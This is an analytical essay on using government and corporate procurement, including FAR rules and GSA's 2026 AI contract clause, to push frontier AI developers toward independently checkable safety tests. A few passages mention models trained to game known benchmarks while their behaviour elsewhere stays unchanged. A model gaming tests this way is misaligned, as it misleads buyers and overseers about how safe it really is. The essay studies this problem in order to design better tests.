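# Can Large Buyers Make Frontier AI Safer by Requiring Published, Reproducible Tests?

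## How a purchase could change what a developer builds

When a government department, bank or hospital buys from an outside supplier, a process called procurement, it can set conditions that the supplier must meet to make the sale. One proposal for making advanced artificial intelligence (AI) safer is for large buyers to refuse any AI model that hasn't passed safety and quality tests that people outside the company can check and repeat. If enough money depended on the result, the developer would build a model that passed. Other customers would also get the safer model, provided the developer sold everyone the same one.

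Purchasing attracts this attention largely because, as of December 2026, no US federal statute sets binding safety requirements for the most capable AI models. President Trump signed an executive order in early June 2026 that directs officials to design a process for testing such models before wider release, but the process is voluntary and the order expressly creates no licensing regime. Tillipman (2026) argues in *‘Voluntary’ Until the Government Is Your Customer* that agencies can still make participation a condition of sale, because they already write their purchasing terms. Kim and Kesari (2026) make a similar case for the states in the Federation of American Scientists' *How State Governments Should Purchase AI to Ensure Fair, Transparent, and Accountable Use*, since better contract language would not require a new AI law.

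### Models, benchmarks and system cards

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models of their day, such as OpenAI's GPT models, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. Frontier developers are the companies that build them. Because these models are general-purpose, a tax office and an advertising agency may be using the same underlying model, one to summarize case files and the other to write slogans.

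Developers compare models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. SWE-bench, for example, consists of 2,294 bug reports and feature requests from 12 open-source software projects. For each one, the model has to change the project's code, and it earns a point if the project's tests then pass.

A safety evaluation tests whether a model can cause, assist or fail to prevent serious harm. Testers might give a model access to a simulated company network and see how far it can break in without help. Unlike a high score on SWE-bench, a high score on this kind of test is a warning. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office of the Commerce Department, is mainly responsible for this work in the US government. According to Tillipman, CAISI had reported more than 40 assessments of AI models by May 2026, including some of models not yet on the market.

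Developers usually publish their own test results in a system card, a report released with the model that describes its tests and known risks. In its March 2023 card for GPT-4, OpenAI described engaging more than 50 outside experts to probe the model for dangerous behavior. Even a long and candid system card is still the developer's account of its own product.

### The steps of a government purchase

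The US federal government is a convenient example because its purchasing rules are public. Most of them are in one rulebook, the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR). Suppose a benefits agency wants an AI assistant to help its staff answer letters from claimants.

The agency first decides what it needs and how to buy it. For a contract above $25,000, it then posts a solicitation on a government website, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Overview of the Federal Procurement Process and Resources* (2023). The solicitation describes the purchase, gives instructions for making an offer, explains how the agency will choose among offers and sets a deadline. Agency staff then evaluate the bids. Under Part 15 of the Federal Acquisition Regulation, they must judge competing proposals solely on the factors specified in the solicitation, so a safety test proposed after the bids arrive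 comes too late to count. If the benefits agency wants to judge bids on whether a claimant could trick the assistant into revealing another person's file, it has to put that in the solicitation.

The agency usually awards the contract to one firm, after checking that the firm is "responsible" (roughly, fit to do the work). Many purchases follow a shorter process. *How Cities Use the Power of Public Procurement for Responsible AI* (Polsky and Doty, 2024) notes that an agency may go straight to a single supplier without competition. For commercial products, which include most AI subscriptions, the Federal Acquisition Regulation's *FAR Overhaul* of Part 12 directs agencies to look first to existing government-wide contracts. For new purchases of up to $9 million, it lets them ask for price quotations without having to score the replies. *FAR Council Issues Second Round of FAR Overhaul Proposed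 Rules* (2026), an alert from the Washington law firm Wiley, reports that virtually all agencies have adopted the overhaul's interim texts. The formal rewrites of Parts 12, 15 and 17 were still only proposals in September 2026, so the text an agency follows can differ from the codified text.

After awarding a contract and receiving delivery, the government decides whether to accept what was delivered. Under Subpart 46.5 of the Federal Acquisition Regulation, acceptance is the government's acknowledgment that what it received conforms to the contract. The contracting officer, the official with authority to sign for the government, makes this decision, ordinarily after the government's own quality checks. An acceptance test is the test that determines whether the delivery is accepted.

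The default is much weaker for commercial products. Under the Federal Acquisition Regulation's *12.402 Acceptance*, the standard acceptance clause is based on the assumption that the government will rely on the contractor's assurances. For commercial services, the interim Part 12 instructs agencies to rely on the contractor for all the inspection and testing needed before acceptance. Unless an official steps in, then, the company that sells the benefits agency its assistant also tests it. Under the codified rule, if a product is complex or its use is critical, the contracting officer can decide that the standard clause is inadequate, and must then write other inspection procedures into the contract. The government may also always refuse an item that does not conform to the contract, but if the contract contains no safety standard, the officer cannot refuse the item for failing to meet one.

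During performance, the agency pays invoices, monitors the work and sometimes modifies the contract. Renewal follows, often through an option, a right to extend the contract on terms the parties set at the start. The Federal Acquisition Regulation's *17.207 Exercise of options* allows an extension only if the contractor's performance has been acceptable and extending is the most advantageous choice, so the agency has another chance to apply a test. The timing is awkward, though, because the officer must also consider continuity of operations and the cost of disrupting them, and by then staff rely on the assistant in their daily work. Renewal may also be years away, since Kim and Kesari found state AI contracts that span a decade or more.

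### Pass-or-fail conditions and scored preferences

A buyer can use a test result as a pass-or-fail condition, which a vendor must meet to be eligible for the contract, or as a scored preference, which improves the vendor's rating but is not required. Tillipman calls the first a floor and the second a discriminator.

Whether the agency treats safety as a minimum or as a scored preference can change which vendor wins. Suppose three vendors' models are tested with attempts to get harmful help from them. Vendor A's model refuses 99% of the attempts and costs $12 million, vendor B's refuses 96% and costs $9 million, and vendor C's refuses 90% and costs $7 million. If the agency sets a minimum of 95% and buys the cheapest model that qualifies, C is disqualified and B wins. A's higher refusal rate doesn't help it win, so A has a reason to spend less on safety next year. If the agency instead scores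 the refusal rate as a preference, C stays in the running and may well win on price. A can also win, but only if the agency judges that the additional safety is worth the higher price.

The Federal Acquisition Regulation's *Subpart 15.1* recognizes both methods, calling the first "lowest price technically acceptable" and the second a "tradeoff". In a tradeoff, the agency must announce the factors and their relative importance beforehand, and must document why a more expensive proposal is worth the extra money. Civilian agencies must avoid the lowest-price method as far as practicable when buying mainly information technology services. They can still set a safety minimum, because the regulation lets an agency combine approaches. An agency could exclude C for missing 95% and then weigh A's better score against B's lower price, which would still reward vendors for exceeding the minimum.

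Tillipman thinks the scored preference is often the more powerful of the two at first, because vendors adjust to it before anyone announces a mandate. She thinks it also tends to become a requirement later. Her example is FedRAMP, the federal program for checking the security of cloud services. It began as guidance to agencies, soon became a practical necessity for selling them cloud services, and ended up in statute. But the effect of a preference must depend on its weight. If safety counts for 5% of the rating, a vendor can make up for a poor result with a modest discount.

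### What makes an evaluation procurement-grade

A procurement-grade evaluation is one that can support a decision like the one between A, B and C, which most test results that a buyer sees cannot do. It has four parts.

The tester publishes the test's method, so bidders and outsiders can read what kinds of task the test contains, how they are scored, what settings the model runs under and what result counts as a pass. Polsky and Doty describe a purchase without a published method, in which an agency needed to compare AI translation products and one vendor declined to reveal its accuracy figure, saying it was proprietary. Tillipman wants common public standards but expects that a frontier benchmark with public prompts and scoring details "will be gamed almost immediately". The tester can still keep the questions in a held-out test set, which developers never see and so cannot train on.

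A test result is reproducible if a second qualified tester, using the same model version and settings, gets the same score within a stated margin. This takes more record-keeping than it might seem. *A Minimum Viable Evidence Package for Public-Sector AI Procurement*, a short practical guide, points out that an agency can receive hundreds of pages from a vendor and still not know which model and configuration produced the reported results, or what will happen when the provider changes the model.

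The vendor does not control the tester, which might be the agency, a central government office or an accredited private firm. Tillipman thinks few agencies could do the testing themselves, because they lack the expertise, the test environments and, for some risks, access to classified information about threats. In March 2026 the General Services Administration (GSA), which runs shared purchasing for federal agencies, announced a joint effort with CAISI to develop more consistent ways of testing AI systems before agencies use them.

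Finally, the buyer's decision to award a contract, accept the product or renew depends on the result. A careful public test that does not affect a purchase is useful research, but it puts no revenue at risk.

A score in a product announcement usually falls short on several of these counts. The developer picks the benchmark, runs the test, decides how many attempts the model gets at each task, and publishes the score if it likes the result. Buyers may well be impressed, but no rule makes them act on the score. But anyone can rerun a public benchmark like SWE-bench on a model that is on sale, and some system cards include work by outside testers. Announcements almost never meet the last requirement, a buyer who has committed in advance to refusing a model that fails.

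### The chain from the buyer's money to everyone's model

A purchasing requirement will make frontier models safer in general only if six conditions all hold, and strength in one can't easily make up for weakness in another. If each condition had an independent 80% chance of holding, the chance of all six holding would be only about 26%. The conditions are not actually independent, since a buyer with a lot of leverage can also insist on a better test, so this figure only illustrates why the idea shouldn't be judged by its most convincing condition.

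1. The buyer matters to the developer. Losing the sale has to hurt more than changing the model would. The developer may not even be the seller, because agencies often get a model inside a cloud service or a contractor's software, and the demand then has to reach the developer through those companies' own contracts.

2. The contract asks for the right thing. On the evidence from the states, contracts seldom do. Kim and Kesari examined state AI contracts in California, Florida and Utah and found that 77% of the provisions were standard boilerplate, while 5.3% dealt with transparency and 2.4% with fairness and accountability.

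3. The test measures it. "Must not help criminals" is a wish until somebody turns it into tasks and a scoring rule, and a model's results on those tasks have to predict what it does with real users.

4. The score is hard to fake. A developer that knows the test can train the model to do well on it while its behavior elsewhere stays the same.

5. A bad result stops the purchase. The official in charge may have a deadline, a single bidder or a staff that already relies on the product. If developers believe that the refusal is real, it may seldom have to happen, since they will fix the model before the test. If they expect a waiver, they have little reason to.

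6. The developer changes the product for everyone, and not for one customer. Polsky and Doty expect this, because technology companies do not want to maintain a different AI system for each jurisdiction. Tillipman points to Section 508 of the Rehabilitation Act, which required federal agencies to buy technology that people with disabilities can use. Vendors found it cheaper to build accessibility into their ordinary products than to keep separate federal and commercial lines. With AI the saving is less certain. Retraining a frontier model is expensive and would normally affect every customer, but a developer can also put a filter or a set of special instructions around the model for a single buyer, at little cost, and leave the model itself as it was.

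## How much bargaining power large buyers have

A developer has little reason to rebuild a model for a customer it could easily do without. In most proposals, the customer is the US government, whose AI contracts look much bigger in press releases than in spending records.

### Federal contracts and developer revenue

In June and July 2025 the Pentagon made awards to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI to build prototypes of military AI tools. Each award had a ceiling of $200 million, according to the Pentagon's digital and AI office (CDAO, 2025). The ceiling is the most the government can pay, and reaching it depended on the Pentagon exercising all its options (Breaking Defense, 2025). The contract database HigherGov lists only $2.0 million, or 1% of the ceiling, as obligated (legally committed) to OpenAI as of March 31, 2026, more than nine months after the award began (*HQ08832590012*).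 It lists the same amount for Anthropic as of August 2025 (*HQ08832590014*).

The Pentagon pays OpenAI more than this $2 million. US Cyber Command signed a $3.5 million agreement with the company in October 2025 and has obligated the full amount, according to HigherGov's *HB00012690001*. In May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies to put their technology on classified networks. Two months later, Senator Elizabeth Warren complained that it had given "virtually no details regarding contractual specifics" (Warren 2026, *Letter to DoD re AI contracts*). The 2025 awards are "other transaction" agreements, flexible deals exempt from most federal purchasing rules, and Poulson describes public transparency for such agreements as "crumbling". Total spending could be several times the recorded sums, and outsiders would have trouble calculating it.

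Civilian agencies at first paid almost nothing. Under a deal GSA (2025) announced in August 2025, each agency could get ChatGPT Enterprise for $1. Six days later GSA announced Claude at the same price for all three branches of government, and in September it added xAI's Grok at $0.42 per agency until March 2027. Vendors are now starting to charge more. OpenAI's next offer charges for usage at a 50% discount, with no minimum order. GSA expected it to take effect in October 2026 and run for 27 months. Robles (2026) reported in *GSA unveils new, token-based OneGov discount with OpenAI* that the Anthropic and Gemini deals were due to expire at the end of September.

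Across federal AI buying, agencies have committed far less money than the headline contract values suggest. Denford, Dawson and Desouza (2026), in *Where does federal AI spending stand in 2026?*, collected 1,743 contracts from September 2023 to March 2026 whose descriptions mentioned AI. The contracts had a potential value of $91.8 billion, of which agencies had obligated $7.2 billion. Defense held 98.9% of the potential value, while the Department of Health and Human Services had contracts worth up to $138 million, so a civilian agency acting alone has very little bargaining power. These totals are only a rough guide to what frontier developers receive, because large established contractors dominate the list and an "AI" contract need not involve a frontier model.

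Among developers, Anthropic's finances are the easiest to compare with this because it has filed an S-1, the document a US company submits before selling shares to the public. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), citing Bloomberg, gives the company's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 as $16.8 billion. At that rate, Anthropic takes in $200 million, the full two-year Pentagon ceiling, in about 26 hours, and $2 million in about 16 minutes.

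The other three companies are harder to compare, since Google's AI revenue is mixed in with its other business and xAI is now part of SpaceX. The award of $200 million over two years comes to $100 million a year, which is less than 1% of revenue for OpenAI and Google, since each takes in more than $10 billion a year. The award probably meant most to xAI, the smallest seller of the four.

The main argument that government is too small a customer is that a contract of fixed size soon gives the buyer less bargaining power when the seller is growing fast. When the Pentagon canceled Anthropic's contract in early 2026, Fortune (2026) judged it no huge blow to a company reportedly on track for at least $18 billion in revenue that year. Anthropic then took in almost that much in a single quarter.

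The government could become a much larger customer. Fortune puts total federal technology spending at about $140 billion a year, of which AI is a fraction. If agencies moved a tenth of that budget to frontier models, they would spend $14 billion a year, about a fifth of Anthropic's current annual rate, although several developers would share it. Obligations have risen steeply from less than $0.7 billion in Denford and colleagues' previous count, which ended in September 2023.

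### When a developer would comply

The developer's choice comes down to a comparison. Let Δp be the increase in its chance of winning the business if its model passes the buyer's test, V the profit it would make from that business, and C the cost of testing and redesign. It complies when

Δp × V > C

C depends on whether the developer changes its main product or builds a separate version for this buyer. The developer will normally choose whichever is cheaper, so other customers get a safer model only if changing the main product costs less.

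In a hypothetical example, a hospital group offers a contract that would bring an AI developer $30 million in profit. Passing the group's safety test raises the developer's chance of winning the contract from 20% to 60%, so passing is worth $12 million in expected profit (0.4 × $30 million). The tests cost $2 million. Retraining the main model would cost another $25 million, for a total of $27 million, while building a separate version with an extra filter would cost another $6 million, for a total of $8 million. The developer builds the filtered version because it is the only option that costs less than $12 million. The hospital group gets a safer assistant, while everyone else still gets the unchanged main model.

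Now suppose five such groups adopt the same test, so that passing is worth $60 million. The developer could afford to retrain its main model, but it would probably build one filtered version instead, because that would satisfy all five groups for little more than $6 million. If each group had insisted on its own variant of the test, five filtered versions would have cost $30 million and retraining would have been cheaper. Agreeing on a single test therefore makes compliance more likely, but it can also make it easier for the developer to leave its main model unchanged. Buyers could avoid this by testing the model with its filters switched off, though they would need the developer's cooperation.

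A change to the main product can also lose sales elsewhere, for instance if the model starts refusing reasonable requests. For Anthropic, this could easily be the largest cost. A $200 million contract paid in full over two years would equal about 0.15% of its revenue at the third-quarter rate. Assuming similar profit margins, a change that lost 0.15% of its other sales would cancel the benefit of winning the contract. The loss would be smaller, or become a gain, if other customers liked the change, as happened when software vendors built accessibility into their ordinary products.

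Separate versions of frontier models already exist, such as the Claude Gov line that Anthropic offers to its national security customers. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) describes a contract document that provided for "OpenAI Mission Models" designed for national security work with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI says that it rejected the wording about refusals and that the signed contract omits it. Whatever the final wording, the Pentagon was seeking its own version, as one would expect from a buyer with unusual needs and enough money to cover the extra cost.

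### Reach beyond the contract

A developer can have much more profit at stake than the contract itself provides, partly because it also sells through integrators, companies that build other firms' technology into larger systems. Claude came into wide use at the Pentagon because Anthropic had agreed to integrate it with the software of Palantir, a data analytics company approved for classified work, according to *A Guide to the Pentagon’s Dance With Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026). An integrator has its own reasons to press the developer. Tillipman points out that a contractor certifies its compliance to the government and may be liable under the False Claims Act, which allows triple damages, if a fault in the underlying AI makes that certification false.

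Anthropic's court filings over the Pentagon's decision to label it a supply-chain risk give some idea of how much revenue a large buyer can affect. Its executives estimated that hundreds of millions of dollars of 2026 revenue from Defense Department work alone were at risk, according to The Standard's *Anthropic executives say Pentagon blacklisting could hit billions in sales harm reputation*. They also thought Anthropic could lose between 50% and 100% of its revenue from defense contractors and others that depend on the department. Anthropic had good reason to estimate high because it was trying to prove harm, and a blacklisting is much harsher than failing one agency's test. Even so, the estimates are far larger than the $2 million in the contract database.

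A federal contract can also help a developer win private clients, because large companies often see high-stakes government work as a sign that a supplier is reliable, according to a news report carried by LexisNexis. The developer may gain knowledge too: *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) reports that all four of the 2025 Pentagon agreements provide for a two-way exchange of information.

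Tillipman argues that the federal government has bargaining power because it is at once the largest buyer, the rule writer and the gatekeeper to federal business, and that contractors rarely walk away from it: "They fight over the terms." The revenue figures make it doubtful that the government is the largest buyer of frontier AI, but it does hold the other two roles. They may explain why OpenAI promised within days to comply with the June 2026 executive order, which could not compel it. Anthropic did walk away from terms it disliked and kept growing, but a court had temporarily blocked the wider federal ban by then, so we can't tell from its results what losing all government business would have cost.

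Agencies can also pool their demand. GSA's 2026 agreement with OpenAI is open to all three federal branches and to state, local and tribal governments, and members of the GovAI Coalition, a network of mostly local agencies, share contract language. So far GSA has used its pooled demand mainly to get lower prices. It says its AI agreements have saved about $1.4 billion, or $400 for each of the roughly 3.5 million federal employees whose access to AI tools they expanded. A buyer that asks for both a deep discount and a demanding safety test in the same negotiation will probably have to compromise on one of them.

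### Banks, hospitals and other companies

Most of Anthropic's revenue comes from private organizations. Business and institutional clients provide more than 80% of it, and more than 1,000 of them spend over $1 million a year, according to MediaPost's *Anthropic Files Draft IPO Registration*. Individually, these clients have even less bargaining power than the Pentagon. A customer that spends $1 million a year provides about 0.0015% of Anthropic's revenue at the third-quarter rate. It would take a hundred such customers to match one year of the Pentagon ceiling.

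Large buyers as a group can put serious pressure on a developer. In Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026), Matt Rogers, who runs the company Mill, calls the risk of businesses switching to cheaper models "existential and, frankly, escalating". This is good evidence that buyers have alternatives, and Rogers considers some open models just as good. But the complaint is about price, and a buyer who switches to a cheaper model may well get one that has been tested less carefully.

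Private buyers have obtained assurance from suppliers before, usually when their own losses were at stake. In 2015 five large US health insurers, including Humana and UnitedHealth Group, told their suppliers to get a security certification from HITRUST, an industry body, within two years. *AI Governance through Markets* (Tomei, Jain and Franklin, 2025) reports that insurers covering cyberattacks charge less to companies with good security and turn away some with poor security. It also reports that AI suppliers have offered unlimited indemnities, or uncapped promises to cover a customer's legal losses, to keep up sales. A bank's lawyers may value an indemnity, but it changes who pays for the damage without changing the model. No buyer in these cases made a frontier developer pass a published test of its model.

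Tomei and colleagues nevertheless make a broader case for governing AI through markets, using insurance, auditing, purchasing and the checks that investors make. Uncertainty about risk holds back business adoption, they argue, so a supplier that can reduce the uncertainty has something to sell. They express the value of an AI investment to a company as

RAV = E(X) − λσ(X)

where RAV is the risk-adjusted value, E(X) is the expected return, σ(X) is the standard deviation of the return (how widely it might vary) and λ measures how much the company dislikes risk. Take a bank that expects a $10 million gain from an AI system, with a standard deviation of $8 million and a λ of 0.5, all invented figures. The system is worth $6 million to it. If a trustworthy test cut the standard deviation to $4 million, the value would rise to $8 million, and the bank should be willing to pay up to $2 million more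 for the tested model. The developer then gains from testing even if it would have won the contract anyway.

The formula's weak point is that E(X), as Tomei and colleagues acknowledge, covers the buyer's private returns and does not count harm to others unless someone adds it. A bank will pay to stop an assistant leaking account details, but it has little financial reason to pay for a test of whether the same model could help a stranger make a biological weapon, because that harm would fall mostly on other people. Private demand should therefore improve reliability and data security more than it reduces the dangers that most worry people about frontier models. Tomei and colleagues do not claim that market forces alone would be enough.

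### What weakens the buyer's position

A buyer can credibly threaten to buy elsewhere only if other suppliers can meet its needs. The Pentagon's eight suppliers for classified networks are OpenAI, Google, SpaceX, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Nvidia and Oracle. GovWin's *The Latest Federal AI Developments Impacting Contractors* (2026) predicts that this arrangement will prevent dependence on any one of them. But several of the eight are mainly cloud or chip companies, so the choice of frontier models is narrower than the list suggests. If every available model fails the test, the buyer has to waive the test or go without a model. Denford and colleagues found that agencies had awarded a significant number of AI contracts without competition, probably because officials believed that only one firm could do the work.

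A shortage of rivals shrinks Δp in the decision rule. Suppose the hospital group has only one serious candidate, whose chance of winning is 90% if it fails the test and 95% if it passes. Passing is now worth 0.05 × $30 million, or $1.5 million. That is less than the $2 million cost of the tests, so the same developer that complied in a competitive market would ignore the request.

Switching costs have a similar effect. Replacing a model can mean redoing security approvals, rewriting instructions, reconnecting software and retraining staff. Anthropic's customers "can walk at any time", according to the headline of Kahn (2026). But PitchBook (2026) estimates Anthropic's net revenue retention at 140%, which means that customers who together spent $100 million one year would spend $140 million the next, even after accounting for those who left. This suggests that few large customers have been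 leaving, but it doesn't show how much switching costs matter, since customers may have stayed because they were satisfied.

Deep discounts can build this dependence. When the $1 offers came out, Josh Gruenbaum, the GSA official then in charge of federal purchasing, told reporters that the price would make adoption "happen that much quicker", according to PYMNTS. Analysts also thought the offers might help the companies build relationships with lawmakers and regulators. An agency that pays $1 a year can't put much pressure on a company by withholding payment. It can threaten to stop using the product, which would also hurt the company's prospects for future sales, but this threat weakens once the agency's staff rely on the product. GSA's USAi platform partly addresses this problem by letting agencies try AI tools before committing to one. GovWin reports that 15 agencies were using it in a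 pilot, with more on a waiting list, and that GSA plans to start charging for it in fiscal 2027.

Scarce computing capacity reduces V. A developer that is short of chips can sell a departing customer's capacity to another customer, so it loses only the difference in profit between the two. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing at roughly $800 billion, about 12 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate, and thinks Anthropic will need more computing. If demand slows, those commitments help the buyer, because the developer has to pay for the capacity whether or not anyone uses it, and nearly every dollar of a lost sale comes out of profit. Buyers would then have the most power to insist on a safety test, though they would also be under more pressure to ask for a lower price instead.

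## What AI contracts require and what happens when a model fails

A buyer can use its bargaining power only through the terms it writes into the contract. US federal AI contracts now have detailed terms on who owns the data, which country the model comes from and how politically neutral its answers should be. On safety, they mostly give the government the right to ask questions, run tests and stop using the model, without setting a score the model must reach.

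### What vendors have to show

In April 2025, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees federal purchasing policy, issued its main memo on buying AI, M-25-22. It directed agencies to include contract terms on matters such as the government's rights in its data, dependence on a single vendor and continued monitoring of the product. *GSA Delays Rollout of AI Procurement Terms and Conditions*, a Wiley alert, traces GSA's own AI clause to that instruction. Each agency decides what to test and what result is good enough. A companion memo, M-25-21, requires agencies to test "high-impact" AI, such as a system that helps decide who gets benefits, before using it, but an agency's chief AI officer can waive the requirement.

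In December 2025 OMB issued a second purchasing memo, M-26-04, on large language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots. It carries out a July 2025 executive order against buying models that contain "ideological biases or social agendas", as Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) describes it. The memo tells agencies to get several documents from the vendor, including its acceptable use policy and a model card or system card with benchmark scores. These give every agency some evidence about the model it is buying, but the evidence comes mostly from the developer, and the memo sets no minimum score for a purchase.

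The closest thing to a pass-or-fail condition on a model's behavior in these rules concerns political bias. Tillipman describes a letter in which the Department of Energy tells its contracting officers to treat compliance with the "unbiased AI principles" in the July order as "material" to whether a vendor can win a contract and get paid. The department warns that a vendor that doesn't comply may lose the contract, and its clause applies to subcontractors at every level. If the letter had been about a safety test, a developer would have had to pass the test to be paid.

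### The GSA clause

GSA's clause 552.239-7001 is the most detailed set of AI contract terms the US government has issued. The agency published drafts in March and June 2026 and received more than 75 comments on the June draft. It issued the final text at the end of September, and the clause became mandatory for new GSA contracts on October 19. The clause covers chatbots, AI agents and other products in which a language model is a material feature and handles government data, according to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, another Wiley alert. The clause overrides any conflicting terms of service.

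GSA issued the clause as a "class deviation", a departure from its codified rules for a whole category of contracts. In *GSA Acquisition Regulation (GSAR) Class Deviations in Response to Executive Order 14275* (Koses, 2026), GSA's senior procurement executive says that a deviation lasts until GSA rescinds it or writes it into the regulation. Contracting officers may add new terms to an existing contract "with appropriate consideration", meaning the contractor gets something in return. So an agency that signed a cheap AI deal in 2025 doesn't get the new rights automatically.

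Under the clause, the government may run automated tests of the model for bias, truthfulness, safety, "unsolicited ideological content" and anything else it chooses, as Will (2026) reports in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*. Zava (2026), in *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window*, adds that the government can test the system as its own users have it, and that the contractor must make its best efforts to provide the tools for doing so. This is useful because a search tool or badly written instructions can introduce faults, so a product can behave quite differently from the bare model that the developer tested for its system card.

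The contractor must also report any material change that weakens the model's safeguards or makes its answers less truthful, within seven calendar days of identifying it. The notice must describe the change, its purpose, how the contractor evaluated it and what harm the contractor found. Suppose a contractor updates a benefits agency's assistant on January 1, and on March 1 its engineers discover that the update made the assistant easier to trick into revealing another claimant's file. The contractor must tell the agency by March 8, after the update has been in use for more than two months. Zava points out that the term doesn't provide advance warning, but he would still copy it into private contracts because a model can change while its name stays the same.

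A separate provision covers planned replacements. Before withdrawing a model, the contractor must make "reasonable efforts" to let the agency use the old and new models side by side for at least 30 days if the version change is major and 15 days if it is minor. An agency with a good set of test cases could find out in that time whether the new model is worse. But if another company controls the model, the contractor only has to pass on that company's notice within five business days and make its best efforts to provide the successor when it becomes available.

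The government can suspend use of the model at any time. The June draft had allowed suspension until the contractor satisfactorily addressed the performance problem. The final wording gives the government a broader right, but the contractor can no longer tell from the clause what would end a suspension.

The financial penalty is modest. If the government terminates an order because of the contractor's failure, the contractor can owe the cost of decommissioning the system, up to 25% of the order's value. That cap is $1 million on a $4 million order, and would have been 25 cents on one of GSA's $1 deals from 2025. In the June draft, the contractor could owe this cost only if it had breached the unbiased AI principles and failed to fix the breach after written notice. A developer would lose far more from the termination itself, especially if other customers heard about it.

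The clause also has a flow-down, a term that the main contractor must pass on to its suppliers. It applies to suppliers that design, develop, deploy or operate the AI, if they handle government data. Bruce Andrews, Nvidia's head of external affairs, had argued for this approach in the summer: "Obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship." That makes sense for protecting data, but it can leave out the company that determines how safe the model is. For example, a contractor might build a claims assistant on a frontier model running in a cloud company's data center. The contractor and the cloud company would both handle claimants' letters, so the clause would bind them. If the model's developer never receives the letters, the flow-down may not apply to it, even though only the developer can retrain the model.

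### A right to test without a passing score

Neither Will, Zava nor *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* describes a minimum safety score, a named test or a duty to publish results in the final clause. The clause lists "safety" among the things the government may assess and lets the government decide later what it means. It clearly provides for a tester that the vendor does not control, which is one of the four parts of a procurement-grade evaluation. It leaves the other three to whoever manages the contract: a published method, a reproducible result and a purchase decision that depends on that result.

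Even a developer that wants to respond would therefore have to guess which test the government will run and what result would lose it the contract, so it can't estimate how much passing would improve its chances. One agency might suspend a model that fails 2% of the time while another keeps using one that fails 10% of the time. So the developer will probably fix whatever its existing customers complain about and deal with the government's tests if they come.

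The June draft let the government run unannounced tests at any time without disclosing its benchmarks or methods beforehand, according to Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins (2026) in *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*. The government had to reveal them only if it cited bias as the reason for acting against the contractor. Hiding the test questions is sensible, but bidders can't tell what standard they must meet if the method and passing score are hidden too.

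ACT (2026), a technology trade group, wanted GSA to give contractors a "high-level and immutable description" of its benchmarks when they sign. ACT was concerned about the bias principles, and its members presumably wanted protection from a test that changed after they had signed. The same disclosure would help a buyer that wanted safer models, because developers can work toward benchmarks that don't change.

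Testing the system as the agency normally uses it protects the agency, but it also lets a developer pass by adding a filter only for government users. In that case, a good result does not show that the unfiltered model, which other customers may be using, would also pass.

The clause requires contractors to provide, on request, documentation and testing methods related to the unbiased AI principles, according to Will (2026), in *‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause*. For AI agents, contractors must also provide a summary of the steps the agent took and the sources it used, to the extent that the system records them. The government receives this material privately, so other buyers can't use it to choose a safer product.

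### Three routes from a voluntary test to a condition of sale

A safety threshold could still become part of federal contracts without a licensing law. Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, describes three ways a voluntary test of frontier models could become a condition of sale, ordered from the most formal and visible to the least.

Congress could pass a law that tells agencies what they may buy, as it did for accessible technology. A statute is the hardest of the three for a later administration to undo. Congress could also use it to specify who runs the test and what happens to a model that fails.

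The president can act without Congress by issuing an executive order, which OMB turns into a memo and agencies then turn into contract terms. The bias rules took this route, going from the July 2025 order to a mandatory GSA clause in about 15 months. That is fast for federal purchasing, but the requirement changed considerably along the way. Under GSA's March 2026 draft, contractors would have had to make "commercial efforts to ensure" that their models followed the principles. Under the June draft, they would have had to "ensure" it. The final clause calls for "reasonable efforts" to make models accurate and objective, and drops most references to the principles. Tillipman told FedScoop that the changes reflect "how unworkable this requirement is both technically and contractually". A safety requirement would have the same problem if nobody could say how to measure compliance.

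The third route needs no general rule. An individual agency could rate bidders higher if they have taken part in the government's testing program, or consider participation when it judges whether a company is fit to do the work. A main contractor could require participation from the developer whose model it uses. Tillipman expects participation to matter even where no solicitation requires it, because no agency wants to have chosen the model behind a major cyberattack and officials would welcome a credential they could point to.

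This last route is probably the quickest, but outsiders would have trouble tracking it. The terms would be scattered across thousands of solicitations and contracts, and the underlying benchmark is classified under the June 2026 executive order. Requiring developers to take part in a test is also weaker than requiring them to pass it, because a developer could get a worrying result and still earn the credential.

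Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that campaigns for AI safeguards, has proposed making safety review a condition of federal contracts. Congress or the president could adopt the idea through either of the first two routes. Requiring the review before the government buys would fix the most obvious gap in the GSA clause. The effect on developers would depend on whether an unfavorable review stopped the sale. The group has also opposed purchasing terms it thought went too far. Its *Response to GSA Draft AI Procurement Clause* (2026) expressed "grave concerns" about the March draft, which would have given the government an irrevocable license to use a vendor's AI system for the length of the contract. GSA removed that license in June.

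### California, the European Union and the United Kingdom

Other governments' purchasing rules also rely more on disclosure than on passing scores. In March 2026 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, ordered state officials to develop certifications in which AI vendors would attest to and explain their safeguards against illegal content, harmful bias and violations of civil rights. That goes beyond the standard contract language Kim and Kesari found in most state AI deals. A false attestation can also expose a vendor to legal trouble, but an attestation describes the company's policies and needn't include a test of the model.

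The European Union's model contract clauses for AI, updated in 2025, come closer to a usable test. They are voluntary templates for public buyers, with a full version for AI systems that EU law classes as high-risk and a lighter one for other systems. The full version gives the buyer a right to audit and has annexes in which the buyer and supplier can specify how accurate the system must be and how they will measure it. A hospital could put a specific accuracy threshold in the annex, but it would have to choose the number itself, and another hospital could choose a different number or none.

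British guidance is less demanding. A government procurement note reissued in 2025 suggests questions buyers can ask bidders about their use of AI, mainly so that officials know when AI is involved. The answers to these questions do not affect a bidder's score.

### Suppliers' objections

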